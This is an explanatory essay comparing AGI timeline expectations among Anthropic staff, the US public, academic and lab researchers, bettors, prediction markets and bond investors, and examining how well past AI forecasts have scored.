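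The Nobel question was the hardest of eight. For each task, starting with writing everyday emails, respondents estimated when AI would be able to do it as well as a skilled professional. The estimates were only about what would be technically possible, whether or not any company would use AI that way.

Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the reported percentages exclude them. Employees could skip a question but couldn't answer "don't know". If the "don't knows" were counted as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, the public's 39% would fall to between 31% and 34%. That would still be more than 80 million Americans, far more than the few hundred people who Aschenbrenner said could see what was coming.

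The 91% covers only the Anthropic employees who answered the poll, so how well it describes the whole workforce depends on how many ignored it. Even if everyone who ignored it would have said no, the staff figure would still exceed the public's 39% as long as at least 43% of employees had answered (0.39 divided by 0.91). Some of them would surely have said yes, so the true threshold is lower. Non-response could make the gap look bigger than it is, but it would have to be severe to create all of it.

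Employees may also have hesitated to tell their employer, even anonymously, that they doubted its central premise. Anthropic had a commercial reason to publicize its staff's confidence, since its shares began trading about five weeks after the survey came out. However, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* reports that the paper repeatedly states that the answers are not the company's plans or official forecasts. Two of the paper's five authors are also well-known academic economists, Charles Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, although Korinek sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council.

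When Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults the same questions in late September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. With samples this large, a five-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Todd found that even AI experts had recently underestimated progress, which gives some reason to think that the staff's answer will prove more accurate than the public's. That doesn't mean the staff are right about everything else they expect by 2030.

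### Agreement about the present

Lab staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could do in August 2026, but disagreed about how quickly that would change. This counts against a common explanation in the scene, that people have longer timelines because they haven't noticed how good the models already are.

Eight tasks make a fairly coarse test, however. Two people can agree that AI writes good emails and can't yet win a Nobel Prize but have very different impressions of everything in between. The two groups' reports of their own work suggest that their impressions do differ. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said that it cut the time a task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff.

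Anthropic's staff also work in an unusual office. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August AI agents were logging six hours for every hour an employee worked. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), a newsletter's account of both Anthropic papers, adds that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, but the agents spent 80% of their time waiting for a person to reply. Someone who sees this every day might reasonably expect AI to do far more by 2030, but might also overestimate how easily a hospital or a building firm could use AI in the same way.

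### How much of their own work people expect AI to do

The survey question closest to AGI was about people's own jobs. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while US workers expected 28%. Over half of the staff put the figure at 80% or more, compared with 5% of US workers.

These answers exaggerate the disagreement about AI, because the two groups do different work. Anthropic's employees mostly work at a computer, and many of them write software, which AI does especially well. American workers include nurses, cooks and electricians. Suppose everybody in both groups believed that by 2030 AI would be able to do 80% of all computer work and 5% of all physical work. (These figures and the ones that follow are invented.)

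- An employee who spends 95% of the day on computer work would answer about 76% (0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 5%).
- A worker who spends 30% of the day on computer work would answer about 28% (0.30 × 80% + 0.70 × 5%).

Those are almost exactly the averages the researchers found, yet nobody in this example disagrees about AI. Differences between jobs probably don't explain all of the real gap, since the two groups also gave very different answers about a Nobel-level discovery, which is the same event for everyone. But the 75% and the 28% are poor evidence of how far apart the groups' timelines are. A fairer comparison would match Anthropic's engineers with engineers elsewhere, and its accountants with other accountants.

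### Agreement about unemployment

Among both lab staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Sacher and colleagues found that this link was very similar in the two groups. They conclude that the groups differ in their experience of what AI can do and don't seem to have different theories of the labor market.

If that is right, a worker in Ohio who came to share the lab staff's forecast for AI would probably also share their worry about jobs, without needing a separate argument about the economics. It would also mean that if City Journal is right that such fears rest on elementary economic errors, the public makes the same errors as lab staff.

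The finding is weaker than it sounds because it comes from comparing different people at one time. A gloomy person might expect AI to replace them and unemployment to rise without inferring one from the other. To rule this out, the researchers would have to follow the same people over time and see whether those who raised their forecast for AI then raised their forecast for unemployment.

The researchers also calculated the economic growth implied by each person's answers, using Anthropic's own model of the economy. This analysis covered the 3,259 adults and 1,093 employees who had answered every question needed for the model. Median implied growth in US output in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. At 17.1% a year, the economy would double in about four and a half years.

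The public's figure is perhaps the stranger one, because the American economy has typically grown by 2–3% a year in recent decades and 5.4% would be an extraordinary boom. Either ordinary Americans expect a boom without realizing it, or the model produces a boom from fairly modest expectations. If the model overestimates growth, the 17.1% is also too high. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the difference between the two groups.

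None of this measures whether people like what they expect. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center, which has surveyed both US adults and AI experts, told Wiblin there was a "night and day" gap between a wary public and very optimistic experts over whether AI will be good for people. Someone can expect AGI soon and dread it, as Kokotajlo does.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

Anthropic compared its staff with the general public, so its survey can't show whether frontier labs differ from the rest of the AI field. People who work on AI, whether at a frontier lab or elsewhere, may expect more from it than people who don't. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a much smaller study, compared lab researchers with academics. Field and his colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September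 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each.

Seven of the 25 interviewees worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, and nine were academics. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviews were about whether AI will automate AI research and whether this could cause an "intelligence explosion", meaning recursive self-improvement that keeps accelerating and no longer needs people.

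Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the possibility that AI could recursively improve itself. Sixteen nevertheless raised technical doubts that progress would become explosive. Many thus thought that recursive improvement was possible but that something might slow it down. The most common suggestion was a shortage of computing power, which came up in 11 interviews.

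Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to AGI through steady improvements to current methods, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. One doctoral student argued that a model might produce plenty of easy ideas but not the rare one that changes a field, partly because even human experts can't recognize such an idea in advance.

Some people didn't fit the pattern. A professor said he saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, because so much of it is searching through possible settings for a model. A researcher at a frontier company rejected the "all or nothing view" of self-improvement and expected it to be gradual. Those who had left frontier companies had mixed views.

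### How far the split can be trusted

With seven lab researchers and nine academics, chance could produce a noticeable difference. Suppose five of the lab researchers and three of the academics saw a clear path (again, invented figures). The gap looks large, at 71% against 33%, but if the eight people who saw a clear path had been distributed at random among the 16, at least five would have ended up in the lab group about 16% of the time.

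The academics were also more junior. Five of the nine were PhD students, while everyone in the lab group was a research scientist. Differences in experience might therefore explain part of the division, although the professor who saw no obstacles doesn't fit that explanation.

Seven of the 25 interviewees came from literature searches for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight from conference workshops, several of them on closely related subjects. Academics who had never thought about an intelligence explosion had little chance of being included. This is another reason the gap in views between lab staff and an ordinary computer science department could easily be greater than it appears in the interviews.

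The remaining ten came through personal networks. Some were recommended by earlier interviewees, and others were contacts from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS), a Berkeley training program for AI safety researchers that Field and colleagues list as their affiliation. These interviewees' views may therefore be less independent than those of strangers. The researchers tried to limit this by asking interviewees to suggest people who might disagree with them and by looking for published critics of the intelligence explosion.

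The researchers used Claude to sort the interviewees into categories such as "clear path" and "major obstacles". Claude read one anonymized transcript at a time and could answer "unsure". Field developed the broader themes alone, so no second reader checked for mistaken interpretations. The quotations are the most reliable part of the study because interviewees could check their own before publication.

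### Encouragement in the labs and skepticism in universities

The quotations are also the most useful part of the study for understanding the scene. Every interviewee at a frontier company reported regular discussions at work about AI improving itself. One said the company's leaders talk openly about worries about this, raise them unprompted and "encourage us to think about them". Another said the discussions are "encouraged by the top" and happen even among colleagues who "are not believers in AGI or something".

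That last remark implies that frontier labs employ people who don't expect AGI, and that these people join the discussions anyway. The habit of discussing a danger can affect what staff treat as normal, even if the managers who encourage it don't tell them what to conclude. The chant at OpenAI may have had a similar effect.

One PhD student said that people who bring up ideas like recursive self-improvement in academic circles risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although people discuss the same ideas freely in Silicon Valley. A professor described skepticism as "a cultural thing in academia", where "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". Another student doubted that most AI researchers think about recursive self-improvement at all.

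If academics know that they gain respect by criticizing and lose it by sounding excited, some who privately expect AGI soon will keep quiet, and academic opinion can't serve as a neutral baseline for measuring how far the labs have drifted. People with long timelines face the opposite pressure at Berkeley parties. One lab researcher said that academics can't discuss the subject for fear of losing funding, but that is an outsider's account, and the academics quoted talk about their reputations instead.

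Both customs have some basis in experience, as each group has learned to distrust the kind of mistake it has seen most often. Academics remember decades of promises about AI that came to nothing, while a researcher who had worked at a frontier company remembered a series of arguments for why progress would stop that "just turned out to be false".

The division may also be partly geographical. A professor from China said that people there thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies just wanted to use AI to make money. Several interviewees with European perspectives reported similar doubts. These are a few people's impressions, but they agree with what Schmidt says about Europe and China in his essay on the San Francisco consensus. Field and colleagues grouped people by employer, so their results can't show whether academics at Berkeley or Stanford,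 who live among lab staff, think more like them than academics in Germany do.

The interviews also predate the sharp improvement in coding agents in late 2025 and METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed. Many interviewees said what would change their minds, and several mentioned better coding or agents that could work alone for much longer. Interviewing the same 25 people again would show whether the academics have moved closer to the lab staff's views now that some of this has happened.

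### Two more distant dates

Experts in large surveys have predicted AGI much later than people in San Francisco commonly do. For years the standard reference was a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper reporting the survey, appeared in a journal only in October 2025, so a reader who goes by the publication date could mistake the forecasts for recent opinion. The researchers answered before reasoning models such as o1 existed, so the survey is best read as a record of what they thought in 2023.

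It still shows how quickly such opinions can change. Sarma and colleagues point out that the 2047 median was 13 years earlier than the median from a similar survey a year before. The median for the full automation of labor moved by 48 years, from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, which gave researchers a good reason to expect AI sooner, but a median that moves that far in one year was probably never much more than a guess.

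A newer panel also gave distant dates. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) polled experts and superforecasters in April and May and published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

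### Why the figures can't simply be subtracted

It is tempting to put these results in a row and conclude that lab staff expect AGI 20 years sooner than everyone else.

| Source | When people answered | Who answered | What they were forecasting | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacher and colleagues | August 2026 | Anthropic staff; US adults | AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% of staff; 39% of adults |
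| Field and colleagues | August–September 2025 | 25 researchers | Whether and how AI will automate AI research | Labs mostly saw a clear path, academics more often saw obstacles |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Experts; superforecasters | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if this happens by 2100 | 2050; 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | AI researchers | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |

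One person could give the most striking answer in three of these rows without contradicting themselves. They might expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, see a clear path to automated AI research, and still choose 2050 for the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone. The word "every" makes that milestone very demanding, because its date depends on the last occupation AI masters. If AI outperformed the best lawyers, accountants and programmers by 2030 but took another 20 years to outperform the best diplomats, the correct answer would be 2050, even though most people would say AGI had arrived long before then.

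The 91% also differs from a median date because it is the share of employees who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. It doesn't show how sure they were. If every employee thought such a discovery was 55% likely by then, nearly all of them might say they expected it, and the result would look like near-certainty.

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates assume that the milestone arrives this century, which also makes them look earlier than they otherwise would. An expert who sees a 20% chance that it won't arrive by 2100 might give a median of 2050 assuming that it does. That expert's overall probability of arrival by 2050 is only 40% (0.8 × 0.5), so their median without the assumption would be later.

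The surveys are also harder to compare because they were taken at different times. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 and the superforecasters surveyed in 2026 both gave a median of 2047, but they were different people answering different questions. The match is a coincidence and doesn't show that forecasts stayed the same for three years. The 2026 panel also answered months before METR's report on Anthropic, so any gap between its dates and forecasts made after the report could reflect the new evidence as well as differences between the groups.

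Sarma and colleagues note that changing how a question is framed can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, even when the milestone is defined the same way. Two surveys could therefore show a ten-year gap between groups that agree completely.

Anthropic asked both groups its Nobel question in the same month and in much the same wording, so the gap of 52 percentage points still reflects a real difference in expectations, even if its exact size is uncertain. The interviews suggest that expectations also differ within the AI field. But we can't calculate from these sources how many years separate a typical lab researcher's timeline from that of a similar researcher elsewhere.

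### What a matched survey would need

None of these four studies asked lab staff and a matched group of outside researchers the same timeline question. Anthropic asked both its groups the same questions, but one group was the general public. Field and colleagues interviewed both lab staff and outside researchers, but too few of them, and the results don't include comparable dates.

A better survey would pair each lab researcher with an outside one in the same specialty and with similar experience. It would define one milestone, such as the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder, and ask everyone for the probability that it arrives by the end of 2028, 2030 and 2035. An independent organization would need to collect the answers, so that doubtful lab staff and excited academics didn't have to reveal their views to their employer or department.

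Matching people on how much they use AI would be harder, because lab staff can use unreleased models that outside researchers can't. The survey could at least compare outsiders who use AI agents all day with those who rarely do. If the heavy users' forecasts were close to those of lab staff, everyday experience of AI would be a likely reason for the gap, though people who already expect a lot from AI are probably also keener to use it.

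The most useful survey would question people before they join a lab and again a year or two later. Interviewees at frontier companies told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often join these companies from academia, and a single survey can't show whether someone arrived with short timelines or acquired them at work. Similarly, four interviewees had left frontier companies, but without a record of what they expected while they worked there, it is impossible to tell whether they left because they had doubts or began to doubt afterwards.

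## Bets, prediction markets and scored forecasts

Someone who bets that AGI will arrive in 2028 loses their stake if they are wrong, while someone who gives the same date in a survey or at a party loses nothing. Friends at the party may approve immediately, and few of them will remember the date in 2029. A bet also requires an opponent, who often comes from outside the group that rewards the belief, and the two have to write down what would count as winning. Someone who has been saying "2028" for effect may realize, when a stranger offers an even-money bet, that their actual estimate is later, perhaps 2032.

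### Why AGI is hard to bet on

Bettors first have to agree on what AGI is. In 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent skeptic of generative AI, offered to bet against him, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, offered to raise the stake to $10 million, as Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk doesn't seem to have accepted. He would probably have lost, since in 2026 he was still predicting AGI for that year. But "smarter than any one human" is hard to judge, because a model can have broader knowledge than any lawyer or physicist and still be worse than both at running an office.

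Bets also pay out late. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, describes a bet with Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but can't say whether for better or worse. He wins $5,000 if one of several dramatic changes has plausibly happened by the end of 2044, and Caplan decides what is plausible. A payment that far away won't do much to restrain what people say at parties in 2026.

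A believer who wins may also have little use for the money. If AGI kills everyone, nobody collects, and if it makes everyone rich, $5,000 hardly matters. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, and that an extra dollar would be worth a fifth as much to them if AGI arrived. They should refuse an even bet and ask for odds of at least five to one. A skeptic who offers even money and gets turned down might wrongly conclude that the believer was bluffing.

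### Paying the believer first

In January 2017 Caplan got round this problem by paying in advance. He gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, who will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI with aims of its own hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030. Under the terms, which Yudkowsky wrote and Caplan (2017) published, Caplan wins if any biological humans are still walking around on the Earth's surface then. The bet is about extinction, not AGI, so Caplan could still win if AGI arrived in 2027.

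This is a good deal for Yudkowsky only if his probability of doom, *p*, is high enough. Suppose money otherwise earns 2% a year after inflation.

- Over 13 years, $100 would grow to about $129.
- He expects to repay (1 − *p*) × $200, because he repays only if the world survives.
- He gains if that is less than $129, which means that *p* has to be above about 35%.

The threshold depends heavily on the interest rate. At 4% it falls to about 17%, and at 5.5% Yudkowsky would break even with no risk of doom, since he could invest the $100 and have $200 by 2030. Caplan therefore called it "primarily a bet" that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan. It differs very little for a believer, who has to spend the money to benefit. If Yudkowsky kept the $100 in the bank for 13 years, he would be $71 short of the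 repayment if the world survived, and would die without having used the money if it didn't.

Yudkowsky warned readers not to infer from the bet that he put the probability of doom by 2030 above 35%. He explained in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his. He therefore asked Caplan to bet on the world's survival, hoping to exploit Caplan's luck. He wrote that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". Another commenter objected that the sum was too small to show sincerity.

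One of the bets Yudkowsky lost in 2016 was that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, would not beat the champion Lee Sedol. He had been warning about superhuman AI for years, but he lost money because he underestimated AlphaGo. He had bet on the same side as a group of superforecasters.

Nobody else took Caplan's offer until 2026, when Greg Colbourn accepted $250 and agreed to repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date. Caplan (2026) points out in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he will now double his money in less than four years, a real return of at least 19% a year. If money otherwise earns 2% a year, the bet is worthwhile for Colbourn only if he thinks the probability of doom is above about 46%.

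Colbourn does seem to believe this. According to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, he thought AGI was zero to five years away and would bring doom with a probability of about 90%. The post describes an earlier prepaid bet on whether AI will kill everyone by the end of 2027. The stake was €10,000, so the objection about trivial sums does not apply. His opponent put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year and wanted to give more to animal welfare.

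Caplan also asks why people who expect doom don't borrow heavily and enjoy their last years. In theory, a bank would give them a better deal than he does. On the same assumptions as before, someone who puts the chance of doom above about 11% gains by borrowing for four years at 5% after inflation. But the calculation treats the tenth expensive holiday as being as enjoyable as the first. It also leaves out the misery of surviving with huge debts, which someone with a p(doom) of 30% would still expect to do. Many worried people would rather use their credit to try to prevent the disaster. Someone with a p(doom) of 90% would find Caplan's question harder to answer, though they could point to other sacrifices, such as the savings and careers some believers have given up.

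### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI until October 2024, bet against Marcus. They listed ten tasks to avoid arguing over the definition of AGI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agreed that doing eight of them would be strong evidence that AI had become general. They left out robotics so that progress in hardware wouldn't decide the bet.

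| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and summarize it accurately; do much the same for a novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventions; learn a new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The best people in the world | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber discoveries; turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

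If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage should accept only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91%. However, both men promised to donate their full amount whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity, and the bet risks their reputations much more than their money.

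Brundage wins only if AI does at least eight of the ten tasks, so even if it does all six of the easier ones, it needs two of the hardest four. A month after the two men announced the bet, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. Metaculus forecasters put a 90% chance on AI mastering the task about proofs before 2030.

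The bet is still open, and the judges may take months after the deadline to decide. Brundage's chances on the mathematical task have probably improved, since Claude has already worked on shortening the computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But the bet requires an AI to translate written proofs into that form, and it must do so for 20 papers in different areas without a single failure. The judges may find discoveries harder to assess, because they will have to decide whether a great theorem counts as science and how much human help to allow. They will also have to agree on what makes a screenplay Oscar-caliber. Brundage could therefore lose because of the quality of an AI's novels, even if AI can match most people at most intellectual work by 2027, which is AGI by the usual definition.

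### A bet on economic growth

A bet from August 2026 needs almost no judging because it depends on an official statistic. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, bet a total of $60,000 that inflation-adjusted US output per person will rise at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. Andrew Ho and the economist Benjamin Moll bet $240,000 that it won't.

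The bettors closed several loopholes. They measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. They count only humans in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems. The payments rise with inflation, and the fast-growth side collects as soon as a quarter qualifies. But nobody has put money aside, so each bettor is trusting the others to pay.

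The odds imply a 20% chance of explosive growth, so Moll should think the chance is lower than that and MacAskill should think it is higher. MacAskill's side may need to think it is much higher, because they would win in a world that was already becoming rich, where the money would matter less to them. MacAskill has partly dealt with this by arranging for his winnings to go directly to a charity working on AI safety or other threats to humanity's survival. If growth of 15% came with serious dangers, that charity might need the money badly, or it might be too late for the money to help.

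The bet should appeal to Anthropic's staff, whose survey answers implied median growth of 17.1% in 2030. That would be enough to win unless the population also grew unusually fast. But the figure came from a model, and many staff might hesitate to bet $10,000 on it. Someone who expects AGI by 2028 could also take Moll's side if they think hospitals and building firms will need another decade to make much use of it.

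### Markets and their rules

A prediction market lets many people bet on the same question. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens, so if it trades at 44 cents, traders probably put the chance at about 44%. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, and Manifold uses play money. Metaculus forecasters submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy, so it isn't strictly a market.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the February 2026 Metaculus forecast as a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. The Kalshi prices in the table come from Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page on a cryptocurrency trading site. The Manifold price comes from Manifold's *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?*.

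| Site | Stakes | What has to happen | Chance before 2030 | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Points | One system passes a four-part test that includes handling objects with a robot | About 25% | February 2026 |
| Kalshi | Real money | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | 44% | April 2026 |
| Manifold | Play money | One system meets several conditions, including expert-level work in at least five fields | 50% | May 2026 |

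All three forecasts were made in the spring, before METR's November report on Anthropic, so the dates may have moved closer since. The three sites were also forecasting different things. 80,000 Hours considers the Metaculus test too strict because a system that could do any office job would fail it if robots were still clumsy. It also considers the test too lenient because a system that passed might be unable to work alone for long or come up with a new scientific idea.

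Kalshi's contract depends on whether OpenAI announces AGI by a given date. OpenAI could build AGI without announcing it, or announce it when few others agreed. In April 2026, the contract for an announcement before 2027 traded at 15%. That September, Greg Brockman said it was "not unreasonable" to feel we were in the AGI era, but he sidestepped the question of whether this was a formal declaration.

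OpenAI's employees may also know about an announcement before other traders do. The Information reported around the end of 2025 that companies were rushing to stop staff from betting on confidential information. Such bets would make prices more accurate, but mainly in markets on what a company will announce next.

The Manifold price is weak evidence because hardly anyone had traded in that market, and a price can stay near 50% because nobody has made the trades that would move it. According to The Information, other traders on Manifold thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. The site's best-known AGI question uses a different rule, quoted in Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*. It requires an AI that can pass a "high quality, adversarial Turing test", in which expert questioners try to tell the machine from a person.

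Metaculus forecasters have also changed their minds. In 2020 their median forecast for the first general AI system was 50 years away. By February 2025 it was April 2030, with a 25% chance of arrival before October 2026 and a 25% chance of arrival after April 2038, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). A year later the median had moved later, to 2033. This suggests the forecasters weren't only absorbing the excitement around them, since that should have kept bringing their dates closer.

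A real-money price can stay wrong for years if correcting it doesn't pay. Suppose that in April 2026 a trader thought the chance of an OpenAI announcement before 2030 was 40%, below Kalshi's 44%. The trader could pay 56 cents for a contract that returned $1 if no announcement came. Its expected value would be 60 cents, a gain of 7% over almost four years, or less than 2% a year. Unless the exchange paid interest on the stake, a savings account would probably earn more.

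### Whether the traders are outsiders

The people who forecast AGI overlap with the people who expect it, although in principle any outsider who thinks San Francisco is carried away can help correct the forecasts by betting against them on Kalshi. Manifest, the annual prediction-market conference, has met at Lighthaven, where much of the scene also gathers. Eli Lifland, who works on the AI Futures Project's forecasts, is also a leader of Samotsvety, a group of unusually successful forecasters. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus forecasters are unusually interested in AI.

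The choice of forecasters can greatly affect the forecast. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters of political events gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety used the same definition and gave about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, which explains part of the difference. Samotsvety's members also knew far more about AI, so their earlier date may reflect better knowledge as well as the influence of the people around them. The superforecasters had already wrongly predicted the growth of computing power.

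AI systems are now joining the human traders. Astral Codex Ten reports that "all eyes were on the AI superforecasters" at the 2026 conference. These are usually frontier models such as ChatGPT or Claude with extra software to guide their research. If several of them trade on an AGI question, the price may partly reflect Claude's forecast of when its successors will match people. Traders built on the same model would also tend to make the same mistakes.

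### Interest rates

Most bond investors are outside the scene, and they bet on the distant future when they lend money for decades. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI soon, whether they expect it to go well or badly. People who expect to be rich or dead have little reason to save, and if people saved less, companies and governments would have to offer higher rates to borrow.

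Suppose a lender normally wants 2.5% a year after inflation, so that $100 becomes $128 in ten years.

- If the lender thinks there is a 20% chance that everyone will be dead by then, they need about $160 in the remaining cases, or 4.8% a year.
- If they think instead that there is a 20% chance of becoming so rich that an extra dollar is worth a third as much, they need about $148, or 4.0% a year.

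Extra borrowing by companies would raise rates further. But the actual ten-year rate in May 2026 was at most 2.4% after inflation, below even the lender's normal 2.5%. On these assumptions, investors were giving AGI little weight.

The main weakness of the argument is that nobody knows what the interest rate would be if no one expected AGI. If it would be 1%, a rate of 2.2% would be consistent with about an 11% chance of doom within ten years. Government borrowing and central banks also move rates, and a data-center boom could too, even if it never led to AGI.

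Critics can also argue that fear of the "permanent underclass" makes some people save more. If enough investors did this, interest rates could fall as AGI approached, the opposite of the usual argument that they would rise. Which effect is stronger depends on whether people mostly expect to gain from AGI or to lose their income.

Another objection is that bond investors may be wrong, and that those who know better can't easily correct them. A fund manager who bets in 2026 that rates will rise could lose clients long before rates go up in 2029, and couldn't enjoy the profit if AI killed everyone. Defenders of the argument can answer that a believer can benefit from low rates without a hedge fund by taking out a long fixed-rate mortgage, which is a more moderate version of Caplan's advice to borrow.

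Low interest rates are therefore some evidence that wealthy investors outside the scene don't share its forecast. They are weaker evidence that the forecast is wrong, especially if those investors have paid little attention to AI.

### Forecasts that people can already score

People who forecast AGI in 2030 also made predictions about progress by now, and those can already be scored. In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of such predictions, including his own from a forecasting panel, where he had expected more progress than most members did.

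| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters); 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
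| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The last row reflects worst on the experts. The researchers were thinking of something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which a mathematics institute offers $1 million each. Todd had given only a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, who named the San Francisco consensus, was among the few who predicted it, in July 2025. Marcus, the best-known critic of that consensus, called his forecast "pure fantasy", but Schmidt was right on this question.

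Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a separate survey, in which the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual score was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated AI by 20 percentage points on a test of hacking skills but were close on most other tests. Those who expected AGI soon were about as accurate as the rest.

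Todd's many misses also offer fewer independent lessons than they seem to. He explains that AI progress sped up in 2024 and that he didn't know whether the faster trend would last. Many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. When the new trend continued, AI beat his forecasts in both mathematics and programming. If it slowed next year, many forecasts that now look too conservative could all look ambitious.

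Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd says they were right. He forecast that frontier AI companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, which may prove too high. People seem to have underestimated what AI could do but not how quickly it would change the economy. This matters for AGI dates because some definitions require only ability, while Moll's bet requires enormous economic growth.

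Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised took up to three times as long as they said. If the same ratio held for longer forecasts, a chief executive's prediction of AGI in three years would translate to three to nine years. But nobody has tested the ratio over such long periods. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to check anyone's accuracy against. A forecaster could be excellent at predicting next year's test scores and still misjudge how far those scores are from AGI.

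*AI 2027* describes a path all the way to superintelligence, so its past accuracy can be turned into a date more directly. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised this to about 75% in July. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. They calculated that at a constant 65%, this would instead happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected slower growth in computing power and research staff to delay it, and AI speeding up its own development to bring it closer. No score from 2025 could have established the size of that second effect, which METR later tried to measure at Anthropic.

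## The Curve, a conference that seats skeptics beside believers

The Curve is a weekend conference that has met every autumn since 2024 at Lighthaven in Berkeley. Its organizers deliberately invite people who disagree about AI. Skeptics can bet against short timelines or forecast a later date on Metaculus without meeting anyone who holds them, but at The Curve they eat with believers. If people keep believing in short timelines mainly because they talk to other believers, a weekend like this ought to weaken that belief.

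### Who gets an invitation

The first conference drew 220 people. The organizers planned for 250 at the second, but about 350 came, according to Second Thoughts' *The Curve 2025* (2025). A few hundred people attended in October 2026. The Golden Gate Institute for AI, which the first conference partly inspired, now runs the event. In 2026 it charged individuals between $450 and $1,200, depending on how early they booked, and offered discounts to people who couldn't pay full price.

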